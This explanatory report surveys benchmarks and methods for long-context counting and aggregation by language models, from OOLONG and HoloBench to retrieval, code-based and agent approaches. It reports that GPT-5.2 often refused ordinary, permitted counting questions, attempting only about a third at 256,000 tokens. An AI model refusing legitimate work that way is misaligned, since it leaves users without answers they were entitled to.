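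Many tests of long prompts require a model only to find something. The best known is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) describe in *You don't need long context*. Testers insert a sentence in a long, unrelated text, such as a collection of essays, and ask for the fact it states. The model can ignore everything else, so the test measures single-fact recall with the source supplied.

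The best models get nearly perfect scores on such tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text, and 96.3% with up to a million. That test is harder than the original because the planted passages resemble the surrounding text and the model has to return a particular one, such as the second poem on some topic.

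RULER, a set of 13 tasks from 2024, went a little further. Eight of the tasks are variants of the needle test, but two ask for the most common words in a long list of random words. Every word in the list matters, so finding one passage isn't enough. The model still doesn't have to judge anything, because "apple" always counts as "apple". It also doesn't need exact counts, so a rough tally may be enough. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the leading models now do so well on RULER that it can measure little further improvement.

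### Thousands of easy judgments

Bertsch and colleagues built *OOLONG-synth*, one part of their *OOLONG* test, from ten existing datasets of short texts with category labels. These include text messages labelled as spam or not, app reviews labelled as positive or negative, and news stories labelled by topic. They gave each item a date and a user number, removed its label, and joined items from one dataset into a text of between 1,000 and 4 million tokens. A text of 128,000 tokens is about twice as long as *The Great Gatsby* and holds roughly 2,400 items of 50 tokens each.

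Counting questions ask, for example, which label is most common or how many messages are spam. User questions may restrict the count to certain users or ask which user sent the most spam. Timeline questions, the hardest for models, ask about changes, such as whether spam was more common before or after a certain date. Eight of the datasets supply 400 test questions at each length, and the other two are for development.

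The researchers chose the mix of labels at random for each text, so knowing how common spam is in real life doesn't help. They also removed items that two weaker models both misclassified, at most 0.635% of any dataset. Many of these items were mislabeled, and a single wrong label can make the reference answers to many questions about the same text wrong.

The other part, *OOLONG-real*, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which friends play Dungeons & Dragons. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and their records provide correct answers to questions such as how many times the players rolled a 20 across three episodes.

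These transcripts are hard to divide into separate items. In one scene, a player says "ten, 16, 18" while adding up the damage from a single attack. In another, a player takes back a roll and makes it again, and the two rolls count as one.

Because the fans' statistics are public, a model could have memorized them. To check, the researchers gave three models the episode numbers without the transcripts and asked 100 of the questions. The best single run got six right, and these seemed to be lucky guesses. A model therefore has to read the transcripts to score well.

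### Scores and text length

The table shows average scores on *OOLONG-synth* for five of the models.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 56.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% |

Only one of the fifteen models with results at 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above 50%. Scores on the transcripts fell similarly. GPT-5 scored 58.7% on questions about one episode and 36.5% on questions about three.

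Part of the decline on numerical questions comes from the scoring rule, which gives 0.75^d points to a number that is off by d. Suppose half of the items are spam and a model's count is always about 1% too high. In a text of 8,000 tokens, with around 75 spam messages, the count is off by at most one and earns at least 0.75. In a text of 128,000 tokens, with around 1,200 spam messages, the count is off by 12 and earns about 0.03, even though the relative error is the same.

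This can't explain the whole decline, because many questions ask for a label, a user, a date or a comparison, and those answers get one point if right and none if wrong.

### Supplying the correct labels

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether models fail at judging the items by repeating *OOLONG-synth* with the correct label written next to each one. The models then only had to find the relevant items and add them up. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points across four models, which suggests that misjudged items were not the main problem.

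Two details suggest that classification isn't the main problem. The gain didn't consistently grow with length, as it would if small classification errors accumulated. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, also gained no more than GPT-5. For the transcript questions, adding background knowledge, such as the level of each spell, raised scores on single episodes by 3.5 points for GPT-5 and 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.

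The researchers conclude that aggregation is the bottleneck. That seems right for these models, but it doesn't mean they classify well enough for exact counts. Suppose a model has to count the spam in a list of 2,400 items, half of which are spam. If it adds perfectly and classifies 98% of the items correctly, it mislabels about 48. Many of these errors cancel, but its count is still off by five or six on average, and it gets only about a third of the points on questions that ask for the count. Correct labels would triple that score, but they would help a model that adds badly much less, since its total would be wrong anyway. Classification could therefore become the main problem once models get better at adding.

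The labels also don't separate errors in finding messages from errors in combining them. A model gives a wrong total whether it overlooks 50 messages or loses count of them. *OOLONG* has no component questions to distinguish these errors, whereas *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* includes questions about single documents as well as totals.

### When the model gives no answer

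Many of the zero scores in *OOLONG* come from missing answers rather than wrong totals. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer to 64% of the *OOLONG-synth* questions, although the text filled only a quarter of its context window. It reached its output limit while still reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro failed this way on 45% of the questions at that length but on only 11.8% at 512,000 tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues don't know why.

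DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, beat OpenAI's o4-mini on the transcripts but did worse than random guessing on *OOLONG-synth*. Another model examined 2,400 of R1's chains of thought and found that 56.3% contained no answer, about three quarters stopped in the middle of a sentence, and about a quarter included discussion of whether the task was possible at all.

R1 often tried to label every item before deciding which were relevant. In one case it ran out of tokens while briefly discussing each of just 21 pairs of sentences. This approach lowers its score more on *OOLONG-synth* than on the transcripts, because nearly every line of *OOLONG-synth* is relevant.

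GPT-5.2 had a different problem. It often refused to answer, attempting only 32% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, compared with 83% for GPT-5. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5.2 got 52.8% right and GPT-5 got 44.5%. As a share of all questions, that is about 17% for GPT-5.2 and 37% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than GPT-5 if it had attempted every question, but the ones it did attempt may have been easier.

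*OOLONG* gives no credit for a refusal, so its scores show how often a model answers correctly but are a poor guide to how well it can count. It is much more informative to report both the share of questions a model attempts and its accuracy on those questions, as the researchers do for the two GPT models.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. GPT-5 nano did better at its high reasoning setting than at its low one only on texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that up to this length, the model has enough room to list a label for every item. Among texts of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly less often when its chain of thought was longer, though this may be because harder questions lead to longer chains of thought.

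### More text or more facts?

In *OOLONG-synth*, a longer text also has more items to count, so the scores can't show whether length or the number of items causes the trouble. Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani (2024) varied the two separately in *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs*, which introduces a test called HoloBench. They turned each row of database tables on subjects such as wine, flights and football into a sentence, such as one giving an airport's city and elevation. A database query calculates the correct answer from the rows included in a text, so the researchers can change the text without annotating it by hand.

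They wrote 90 questions and used texts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. In one set of tests, 2,000 tokens were relevant to the question, however long the text was. In the other, half of the text was relevant, or 32,000 tokens in the longest texts. The table shows how five of the 14 models, all from 2024 or early 2025, did on the shortest texts and on both kinds of longest text.

| Model | 4,000 tokens, 2,000 relevant | 64,000 tokens, 2,000 relevant | 64,000 tokens, 32,000 relevant |
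|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 44.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 52.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.2% | 53.0% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5% | 53.6% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini | 68.6% | 42.7% | 22.4% |

Maekawa and colleagues conclude that the amount of relevant information matters more than the length of the text. GPT-4o scored 52.0% with 2,000 relevant tokens in a 64,000-token text, but only 45.3% with 8,000 relevant tokens in a 16,000-token text.

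The paper's figures don't support this as a general rule. Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.8% and 55.1% in the same two conditions, so that model did worse with the long text. For ten of the 14 models, the score fell more when 60,000 tokens of irrelevant text were added than when half of the text was then made relevant, although the difference was tiny for two of the ten. Both changes clearly lower scores, and which lowers them more depends on the model.

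Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of question. Questions about a maximum or minimum, such as the capacity of the largest classroom, were the easiest at every length. To find a maximum, a model only has to keep the largest value so far, and mistakes about most of the other values don't matter. Accuracy on counts and averages fell noticeably as the texts grew. Every relevant item affects these answers, and the precision a network needs for a count grows with the number of items.

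The way a model fails can change with the length of the text, as it did when GPT-4o was asked which airport receives flights from the most other airports. With 4,000 tokens of text, it listed all the relevant flights and answered correctly. With 8,000, it found the right airports but miscounted them. With 64,000, it gave a wrong answer without listing the flights first. A chain of thought helped on every type of question, and GPT-4o rarely solved the aggregation questions without one, but it seems to have stopped writing out the steps when there were too many.

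### The same tosses, listed or counted

A direct way to isolate the counting step is to give a model the same evidence as a list and as a finished count. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with coin tosses. The prompt describes a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads, then gives either a record, which lists 16 or 64 tosses in order as H or T, or a summary, which states the number of heads and tails. Both versions then list 16 new tosses, and the model has to estimate the chance that the next toss is heads.

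If the old evidence has k heads in n tosses and the new evidence has j heads in m tosses, the pooled proportion is

(k + j) / (n + m)

A common alternative, Laplace's rule, adds one to the numerator and two to the denominator, which hardly changes the result. The researchers accepted answers from either method. The table shows how often three Qwen models matched the true pooled proportion when they could reason first.

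| Model | Record of 16 | Summary of 16 | Record of 64 | Summary of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 93% | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 90% | 64% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96% | 99% | 77% | 99% |

With 16 old tosses, it made little difference whether the model had to count them. With 64 old tosses, the models were right 64% to 79% of the time when given the record and 94% to 99% of the time when given the summary. The new tosses can't have caused this gap, since both versions listed them the same way.

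The models can combine totals reliably, but they often get a total wrong when they have to count only 64 letters. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, its answer matched its wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, then correctly calculated 41% from 26, when the right answer was 42%.

Counting also takes many tokens. When the prompt listed 64 old tosses, the models used a median of 1,926 to 11,149 tokens per answer, at least twice as many as when it gave the summary. This helps explain how a model can reach its token limit on thousands of app reviews.

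A summary lets the model read a quantity it would otherwise have to aggregate. This helps much less if the model answers immediately. Suppose the old evidence is 16 heads in 64 tosses, or 25%, and the new evidence is 12 heads in 16 tosses, or 75%. The pooled proportion is 28/80, or 35%. A model that gives the two sets of tosses equal weight, despite their different sizes, would answer 50%.

Li and colleagues measured this weight by varying the old and new proportions and comparing how strongly each affected the answer. Without reasoning, the three models treated 64 listed tosses as if they were 17 to 30, and 64 summarized tosses as if they were 16 to 107. With reasoning, they treated both as if they were 58 to 67. So a model can read a stated count correctly but fail to use it properly until it writes out the calculation.

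The immediate answers are also consistent with attention computing averages, which preserve a share better than a count. When there were no new tosses to add, Qwen3.8-27B's immediate estimates closely followed the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses, but it stated the correct number of heads only 7% of the time.

Some of the latest commercial models do much better on this small task. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 old tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were listed or summarized. GPT-6 Sol gave them a weight of 67 to 72 when they were listed but only 39 to 49 when they were summarized. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them a weight of 66 in both formats, but its reasoning can't be switched off, so it may have written the counts down first.

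### Searching instead of reading

GPT-5 scored lower when it searched *Critical Role* transcripts than when it read them in full, even though most of a transcript is irrelevant to a given question. Bertsch and colleagues tested searching with an agent, a program that lets a model act in several steps. GPT-5 could take up to five steps, and in each one it could search for lines by keyword or run code. The agent scored about 43% with one transcript and 28% with two, which was 16.2 and 17.7 points lower than GPT-5 scored by reading them directly.

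A likely reason is that the relevant lines often don't contain the words in the question. When the game's host asks everyone to roll dice, some players reply with just a number, such as "Ten" or "12". A search for "roll" finds the request but not those replies. The limit of five steps probably hurt too, because a two-episode transcript may contain far more rolls than a few searches can return.

Maekawa and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models only the 2,000 tokens that best matched the question. In a text of 4,000 tokens, half of them relevant, this selection could cover everything the model needed, and it slightly helped GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B. In a text of 64,000 tokens, the selection could cover at most a sixteenth of the relevant part, and the large models did better with the full text. Llama 3.1 8B still did better with the selection, but only because its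 score with the full text was so low (1.1%).

### Models of late 2026

There don't seem to be published *OOLONG* scores for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable. The newest model with a score is GPT-5.6 Sol, which Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested in *LongHarness Bench* on 50 *OOLONG-synth* questions at 128,000 tokens. It scored 64% when it read the text directly. GPT-5 scored 46.4% at the same length, so models have probably improved, but the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from only 50 questions.

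The same model scored between 70% and 86% with four harnesses, which are programs that let it search the text, run code or call other copies of a model. The highest-scoring harness, mini-swe-agent, was also the cheapest, at $0.22 per question compared with $0.69 for reading directly. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5 on texts of up to 4 million tokens. Its score rose from 59.2% when it read the text directly to 71.8% when it worked as a coding agent.

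These gains don't contradict the search agent's poor result. The items in *OOLONG-synth* are separate, so an agent can split the text into pieces, label each item and add up the results with a program. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that direct reading is still worth testing, because people often upload a long document and ask a question about it. Item boundaries are much harder to identify in the transcripts.

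Models that read the text directly could also do better on other tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several leading models did well on the basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but all scores fell sharply when the tasks became harder. Most of these tests limited the output to 16,000 tokens, so some models may again have run out of output tokens.

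Pham and colleagues also wrote four new tasks, which can be used to compare following a chain with compiling a list. In one, the model has to follow eight steps through 320 records of computer programs, where each step's output determines what to look for next. Reading directly, GPT-5.6 Sol got 94% of these right. In another, it had to read documents about 160 people and name the five who met several conditions, and it got the list exactly right 58% of the time. In a third, it had to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradicted the rest, and it did so 44% of the time.

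Following a chain through a long text is therefore easier for this model than making a complete list from one. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because a mistake on one memo makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model with a 95% chance of catching each of the 15 memos would produce a perfect list only 46% of the time.

With mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol found all 15 memos every time, at half the cost of reading directly. It put the facts from the memos in a table and ran a short program to check them against one another. But on the task about people, its score fell from 58% to 42%. That task required recognizing, for example, that a "fondness for watermelon" means that someone enjoys fruit, which a program that compares table entries can't do.

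## Aggregating over collections too large to read at once

A company's files or the research literature on a disease can be far too large for a prompt, so a program has to choose what the model reads. That works well for a single fact, which needs only one good passage. But for a count, every relevant passage the program leaves out is missing from the total.

### How retrieval works

In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, the search program first builds an index. It cuts every document into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When someone asks a question, the program computes an embedding q for the question too and scores each passage, with embedding c, by

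similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

This score is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The program copies the k highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model answers from those. Other search programs score passages by the words they share with the question. The most common formula for this, BM25, gives rare words more weight.

If a system retrieves the top 20 passages (k = 20), it can answer who the mayor of Tarnbridge is as long as the notice that names the mayor is anywhere among them, even if the other 19 are useless.

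Now suppose 1,000 towns have published notices, and someone asks how many of their mayors were born abroad. The correct answer is 60. The program again fetches 20 notices. Even if all 20 are about foreign-born mayors and the model reads them perfectly, it counts 20. In general, a search that returns k passages can find at most a fraction k/R of the R relevant ones, which here is a third. A better model doesn't help, because the other 40 notices aren't in the prompt and nothing there shows that they exist.

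Other aggregates go wrong in different ways. If the ranking has nothing to do with age, the oldest of the 60 mayors has only a one in three chance of being among the 20. An average could still be roughly right if the 20 notices were a random sample, but the program picks the ones that most resemble the question, so they may differ from the rest.

Raising k to 60 works only if the search ranks all 60 relevant notices above the other 940. If each one independently has a 90% chance of ranking in the top 60, the program finds all of them 0.2% of the time. The ranking is also difficult because the notices contain "Graz" or "Lagos" rather than "abroad". Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025) add in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* that embeddings handle conditions such as "before 2020" poorly, and that splitting a long report can separate a passage from the context that explains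 it.

Some systems first turn the text into a graph of people, things and the relations between them. According to *NGDBench* (2026), these systems still pass a limited number of top results to the model and make errors on aggregation questions.

### Finding every match

*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGGBench, a test of how much of the relevant evidence a system finds. It has 362 questions about 45 research papers, such as how many datasets researchers use for multi-hop question answering. A language model checked every passage against every question, and people then verified the likely matches, changing about 10% of the model's labels.

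The researchers then added unrelated documents and dropped questions that had become too general. The additions raised the number of passages from 4,755 to 16,294. Relevant passages make up as little as 0.85% of this larger collection according to the paper's introduction, but 1.09% based on its detailed count of 178 passages.

They also built an agent, DFA, that works in three stages. It first resolves ambiguities in the question, such as what "recent" means. It then filters the passages repeatedly, keeping the discarded ones so it can backtrack if a filter removed too much. Finally, it has a model check the remaining passages in batches and merge duplicates. When asked how many papers apply to the legal domain, it searched for words such as "legal" and "law" and found every relevant passage, while ordinary retrieval ranked one of them too low.

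The table shows results with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. LightRAG and HippoRAG are graph-based systems.

| Method | Evidence found, 45 papers | Average count error | Evidence found, larger collection | Average count error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0% | 3.9 | 0% | 3.7 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 4.2% | 3.5 | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| LightRAG | 9.6% | 3.5 | 3.1% | 3.0 |
| HippoRAG | 4.1% | 3.5 | 9.2% | 2.4 |
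| DFA | 62.3% | 2.7 | 21.1% | 3.2 |

Zhu and colleagues report that DFA finds up to five times as much evidence as the alternatives. This holds for the 45 papers, but the advantage shrinks to about four times if LightRAG may fetch 50 passages, which lets it find 14.7% of the evidence. In the larger collection, DFA found only about twice as much as HippoRAG. Using a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, raised DFA's share of the evidence there substantially, to 49%.

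Ordinary retrieval had the smallest count error in the larger collection, although it found almost nothing. This is probably because more than half of the 362 questions have an answer of five or less, so a system that finds only one or two matches is rarely off by much. Count error alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a system found everything.

Ordinary retrieval found only 7% of the evidence in this test with 50 passages, which should usually have been enough because no question has more than 29 matching items. The limit on k was therefore not the main obstacle. The average count error also rose from 46% of the correct count with five passages to 186% with 50. A system that only misses items can't be off by more than 100%, so the extra passages must have led the model to count things that didn't qualify.

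### Supplying the right documents

Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *MONACO*, collected 1,315 questions that people might really want answered. They asked crowd workers to write questions for imaginary users such as a history professor or an amateur chef. One question is whether women are more likely to lead left-wing than right-wing parties in Europe, and answering it takes facts from 719 Wikipedia pages. The questions need 43 pages on average, with a median of 12.

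The researchers tested 15 models closed-book. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2%, and answered 38.7% of the questions perfectly. Like every other model, it missed correct items more often than it gave wrong ones, with a precision of 68.1% and a recall of 59.5%. On the lists that serve as intermediate steps, GPT-4o's recall was 61% when the list had two to five items, 54% when it had 21 to 100, and 28% when it had 101 to 500. Its precision didn't fall, so on long lists it gave mostly correct items but stopped far too early.

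They then gave two models either the top 20 results of a BM25 search or all the documents that the human annotators had used.

| Model | No documents | Top 20 search results | All the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 37.3% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.7% | 35.1% | 58.8% |

Search made both models worse, even though the prompt told them to ignore unhelpful documents. This is probably because a model treats a few relevant pages as a complete set, so it lists the items it finds there and leaves out others it could have recalled.

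Supplying the right documents raised the scores by only about 10 points, compared with at least 34 for supplying the source page in *ListQA*. A single page usually held all the items in *ListQA*, while here the facts are scattered over many documents and the model often has to compare or calculate afterwards. This suggests missing knowledge explains less of the difficulty when an answer draws on dozens of sources. However, the two tests used different models, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are well behind current ones. Wolfson and colleagues also didn't test agents that search repeatedly.

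### Extracting results for a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers must first extract the same details from every paper, including who took part, which variables the study compared, which statistical method it used, and how strong the association was. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, without tools, on this extraction, using 52 papers from five fields.

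| What the model had to extract | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Each variable | 0.44 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with the statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with method, conditions and size of the effect | 0.00 |

The score of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's error analysis, which reports an average recall of 0.32 to 0.45 on the same task, depending on how many results a study contains. So the exact figure is doubtful, but scores clearly fall as the model has to keep more details together.

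The models often found the right pieces but connected them wrongly. In 15.5% of the wrong pairs, they swapped the predictor and the outcome. When the models read one paper at a time, 21.6% of their wrong answers to the two longest tasks combined a real pair with a method, effect or condition from elsewhere in the paper. Both models did better overall when they read each paper separately than when they read all the papers in a field at once.

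Small extraction errors can do great damage to the combined result. In a common form of meta-analysis, the pooled estimate is

pooled effect = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

where y_i is the effect in study i and w_i is its weight, which is larger for more precise studies. If five equally weighted studies each find an effect of 0.30 and a model reverses the sign of one, the pooled effect falls to 0.18. One wrong sign has removed 40% of it.

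Weighting can make this much worse. One of the nine medical studies in the test had 1,323,052 participants, 95% of the total. If a model reads the other eight sample sizes correctly and misses this one, its recall is 89%, but the average sample size it calculates drops from about 155,000 to 8,600. A wrong effect for that study could also determine the pooled estimate. Some mistakes are harmless. For example, swapping the two variables doesn't change a correlation, although it can change a regression coefficient.

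Tan and D'Souza saw the same amplification in simpler totals. The models extracted sample sizes with an F1 of 0.66, but counted the studies with more than 100 participants correctly in only 20% of cases. Some of these failures may be counting errors, since the models couldn't run code.

### Moving work out of the model

There are three main ways to relieve the model of part of this work.

| Remedy | Work that moves out of the model | Errors that remain |
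|---|---|---|
| Put the facts in a table and query it | Going through every document, filtering, arithmetic | Misread values, missing columns, a query that doesn't match the question |
| Filter and count documents with code | Searching the full text, combining groups, counting | Conditions that match the wrong documents |
| Split the text among repeated model calls | Keeping track of the pieces and the results so far | Wrong judgments about a piece, a bad division of the work |

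**Tables.** Koshorek and colleagues' system, S-RAG, reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes a set of columns. For the mayors, these might be town, name and country of birth. A model then reads each document separately and fills in one row. A model translates each user question into SQL, a standard language for querying databases, and the database calculates the answer. No relevant document drops out because of a low rank, and the arithmetic is exact.

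The values can still be wrong, and these errors matter most when the thing counted is rare. Suppose a model misreads 2% of the 1,000 mayors' birthplaces in a way that changes whether they count as foreign. It misses about one of the 60 foreign-born mayors but adds about 19 of the other 940, so the count from the database is about 78. A person can check the rows behind that number, which is much harder when the model counts internally.

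A table also lacks the information needed to answer questions about details that have no column. For these questions, S-RAG can use the table to narrow down the documents and then run an ordinary search over them, but this brings back the limit on k.

To test S-RAG, Koshorek and colleagues had a model write 350 hotel pages, each from one row of a table, and wrote questions that require combining information from several pages. S-RAG answered 51.8% correctly when it had to choose its own columns, a modest score given that the pages came from a table in the first place.

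**Filters and code.** *ScalableRAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that works without a table. The agent writes text patterns that divide the documents into matches and non-matches, and names each group. It can then combine groups, extract numbers from them and count the results exactly. After each filter, it gets a count of the rejected documents that contain an important word from the question, which can reveal that the pattern was too strict.

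On a set of 50 hotel pages, this agent scored 71.7%, S-RAG scored 35.5%, and A-RAG, an agent that searches repeatedly but keeps its results only as text, scored 31.5%. Removing the named groups lowered the new agent's score to 38.4%, so the groups account for most of its advantage. On four tests of more ordinary questions, the new agent and A-RAG both averaged about 75%, so the groups help specifically with aggregation. All the systems used GPT-4.1. The researchers work at Cohesity, a data management company.

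The agent's count is exact for the condition it wrote, but the condition may be wrong. A filter for "Austria" misses a notice that mentions only Graz, and it also counts a mayor whose husband was born in Vienna, Austria. Such mistakes are probably harder to notice in larger collections. On all 350 hotel pages, the same agent scored 56.0%, and a version with a simple word index scored 62.4%.

The hotel pages are also an easy case, because they are short and all describe the same kind of thing. Fifty of them come to about 30,000 tokens, which a current model could read in full.

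**Repeated model calls.** Code can count the reviews that contain the word "bad", but it can't determine whether a review is negative. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, therefore let the code call a model. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment, and the main model at first receives little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to another model with a small question, and saves the answers. Code can then add them up. If deeper recursion is allowed, the models that receive the pieces can divide them again.

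The table compares ways of using GPT-5 on two tests. The first has 50 *OOLONG* questions about 131,000 tokens of text. The second, a variant called OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 questions whose answers are lists that depend on nearly every pair of entries. A text with 1,000 entries has almost 500,000 pairs.

| Method | *OOLONG* | Cost per question | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 44.0% | $0.14 | 0.1% |
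| Code without further model calls | 36.0% | $0.37 | 43.9% |
| One level of model calls | 56.0% | $0.43 | 58.0% |
| Three levels of model calls | 58.0% | $0.51 | 76.0% |

Code alone lowered the *OOLONG* score, probably because those questions depend on judging what each entry means. Adding model calls raised the score 12 points above direct reading, although with 50 questions some of that gain could be chance. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance. Part of it may come from the length of the answers, since the system can build a long list in a variable instead of writing it out token by token.

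The calls can also introduce errors. With Qwen3-Coder, one level of calls raised the *OOLONG* score from 36% to 48%, but two levels lowered it to 26%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to faulty code, which the model often wrote and each further level repeated.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other models, using 20 questions per test and shorter texts. With one level of calls, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% on *OOLONG*, but the zero came partly from answers in the wrong format. Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% when reading directly to 60.0%. In one case it returned the line of code that would print its stored result instead of the result itself.

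Both models always found a single planted fact when they read the text directly, but were less reliable when they used model calls. When DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" in a text, it once gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. With two levels of calls, its average time for this lookup rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Splitting a text therefore makes sense when a model can't process it reliably in one go, but can otherwise make answers slower and less reliable.

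### Agents in an office archive

Recent agents can choose among these methods themselves. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,664 real workplace files, such as official reports and statistical yearbooks. The files contain 372 million tokens and form eight collections on subjects such as law, finance and health. Each of the 362 questions has one numerical answer that depends on several files in one collection.

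In one question, the agent has to identify a German renewable energy technology, calculate the average growth of its subsidized output from a regulator's series of reports, and subtract the average growth of investment in new plants, taken from three ministry documents. Questions like this require linking several steps and calculating more than counting exhaustively.

The agents could search the files and run code, with a limit of 200 steps and one hour. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.4% right, GPT-5.5 got 54.7%, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 got 50.0%. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers got 33 right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 24.

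These scores probably understate how well the agents handle ordinary office questions, because Guo and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models all answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of a sample of the removed questions.

The program around the model also made a large difference. On 104 of the questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with mini-swe-agent, the simple harness used in the main test, and 68.3% with OpenHands, a richer one. In the main test, its most common failure was running out of time, steps, memory or room in its prompt, which happened on about a quarter of all questions.

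Most of the stronger models' other failures came from skipping a necessary file, taking the wrong value from the right file or ignoring part of the question. Code doesn't prevent these mistakes. On one question, some models reported growth of 151% instead of 51% because they converted a ratio of 1.51 to a percentage without subtracting one.

How files are organized can matter more than how many there are. Putting all eight collections into one folder lowered GPT-5.5's score on the 104 questions from 54.8% to 38.5%. With the same files in eight labelled folders, it scored 56.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in both cases, so not every model benefits equally from the labels.

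There don't seem to be published scores on AGORA, AGGBench or MoNaCo for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or the latest Claude models. The closest evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol, using mini-swe-agent, got a perfect score on the 700 memos. But those memos were few enough to fit in its prompt and required much less searching than an archive of thousands of files.

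## How test sets separate aggregation from recall

When an agent gives the wrong total for an office archive, it may have skipped a file, misread a value or added incorrectly. To find out which, a tester has to ask about the same facts one at a time and in combination, keeping everything else the same.

### Matching the questions

The tester starts with similar facts whose values are certain, such as the birthplaces of the mayors of twenty towns, and writes a component question for each, such as "Where was the mayor of Tarnbridge born?" To count the mayors born abroad, the model must also judge that a birthplace such as Graz is abroad, so the tester adds a question about that for every town. Towns with English-born mayors are included because wrongly counting one of those mayors makes the total wrong, just as missing a foreign-born mayor does.

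The aggregate questions then use only those facts. A program should calculate their answers from the table that holds the component answers, so that the two sets are always consistent.

The aggregate should not appear in any source, or the model could recall it. A newspaper might report how many of the twenty mayors were born abroad, but nobody will have reported it for Tarnbridge and four other towns picked at random. There are 15,504 ways to choose five towns from twenty, so a few facts are enough for a large test. However, each town is in a quarter of the groups, so one error about a mayor's birthplace affects many answers, and 200 such questions are less informative than 200 unrelated ones.

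The tester should ask the component and aggregate questions in separate sessions. If the model has just listed five birthplaces, they are in its prompt, and counting them no longer requires recall. The tester must also apply the same rules on written reasoning to both kinds of question, because reasoning helps models recall single facts.

Yes-or-no components are risky because a model can guess them. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 90% right. It will get all five components right for 59% of the groups but know all five for only 33%. Asking for the birthplace itself, in more than one wording, removes most of the correct guesses.

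### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 200 aggregate questions with five components each, and a model gets 90% of the components right. If the errors are independent, the model should get all five components right for about 118 questions (0.9^5, or 59%). The table shows an invented result.

| | Aggregate right | Aggregate wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five components right | 70 | 48 | 118 |
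| At least one component wrong | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| All questions | 80 | 120 | 200 |

aggregation gap = 48/118 ≈ 41%

The model's raw score is 80 out of 200, or 40%, but only 48 of its 120 failures are clearly failures of aggregation. In the other 72, it also had a component wrong, so missing facts could explain them. A model that knew 83% of the components and combined them perfectly would also score about 40%, with a gap of zero.

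Dividing the raw score by 59%, the score that perfect combination would earn, gives 68%, which implies a gap of 32%. This understates the gap because the model had a component wrong in ten of the 80 questions whose aggregate it got right. Those ten were lucky guesses or cases where errors canceled.

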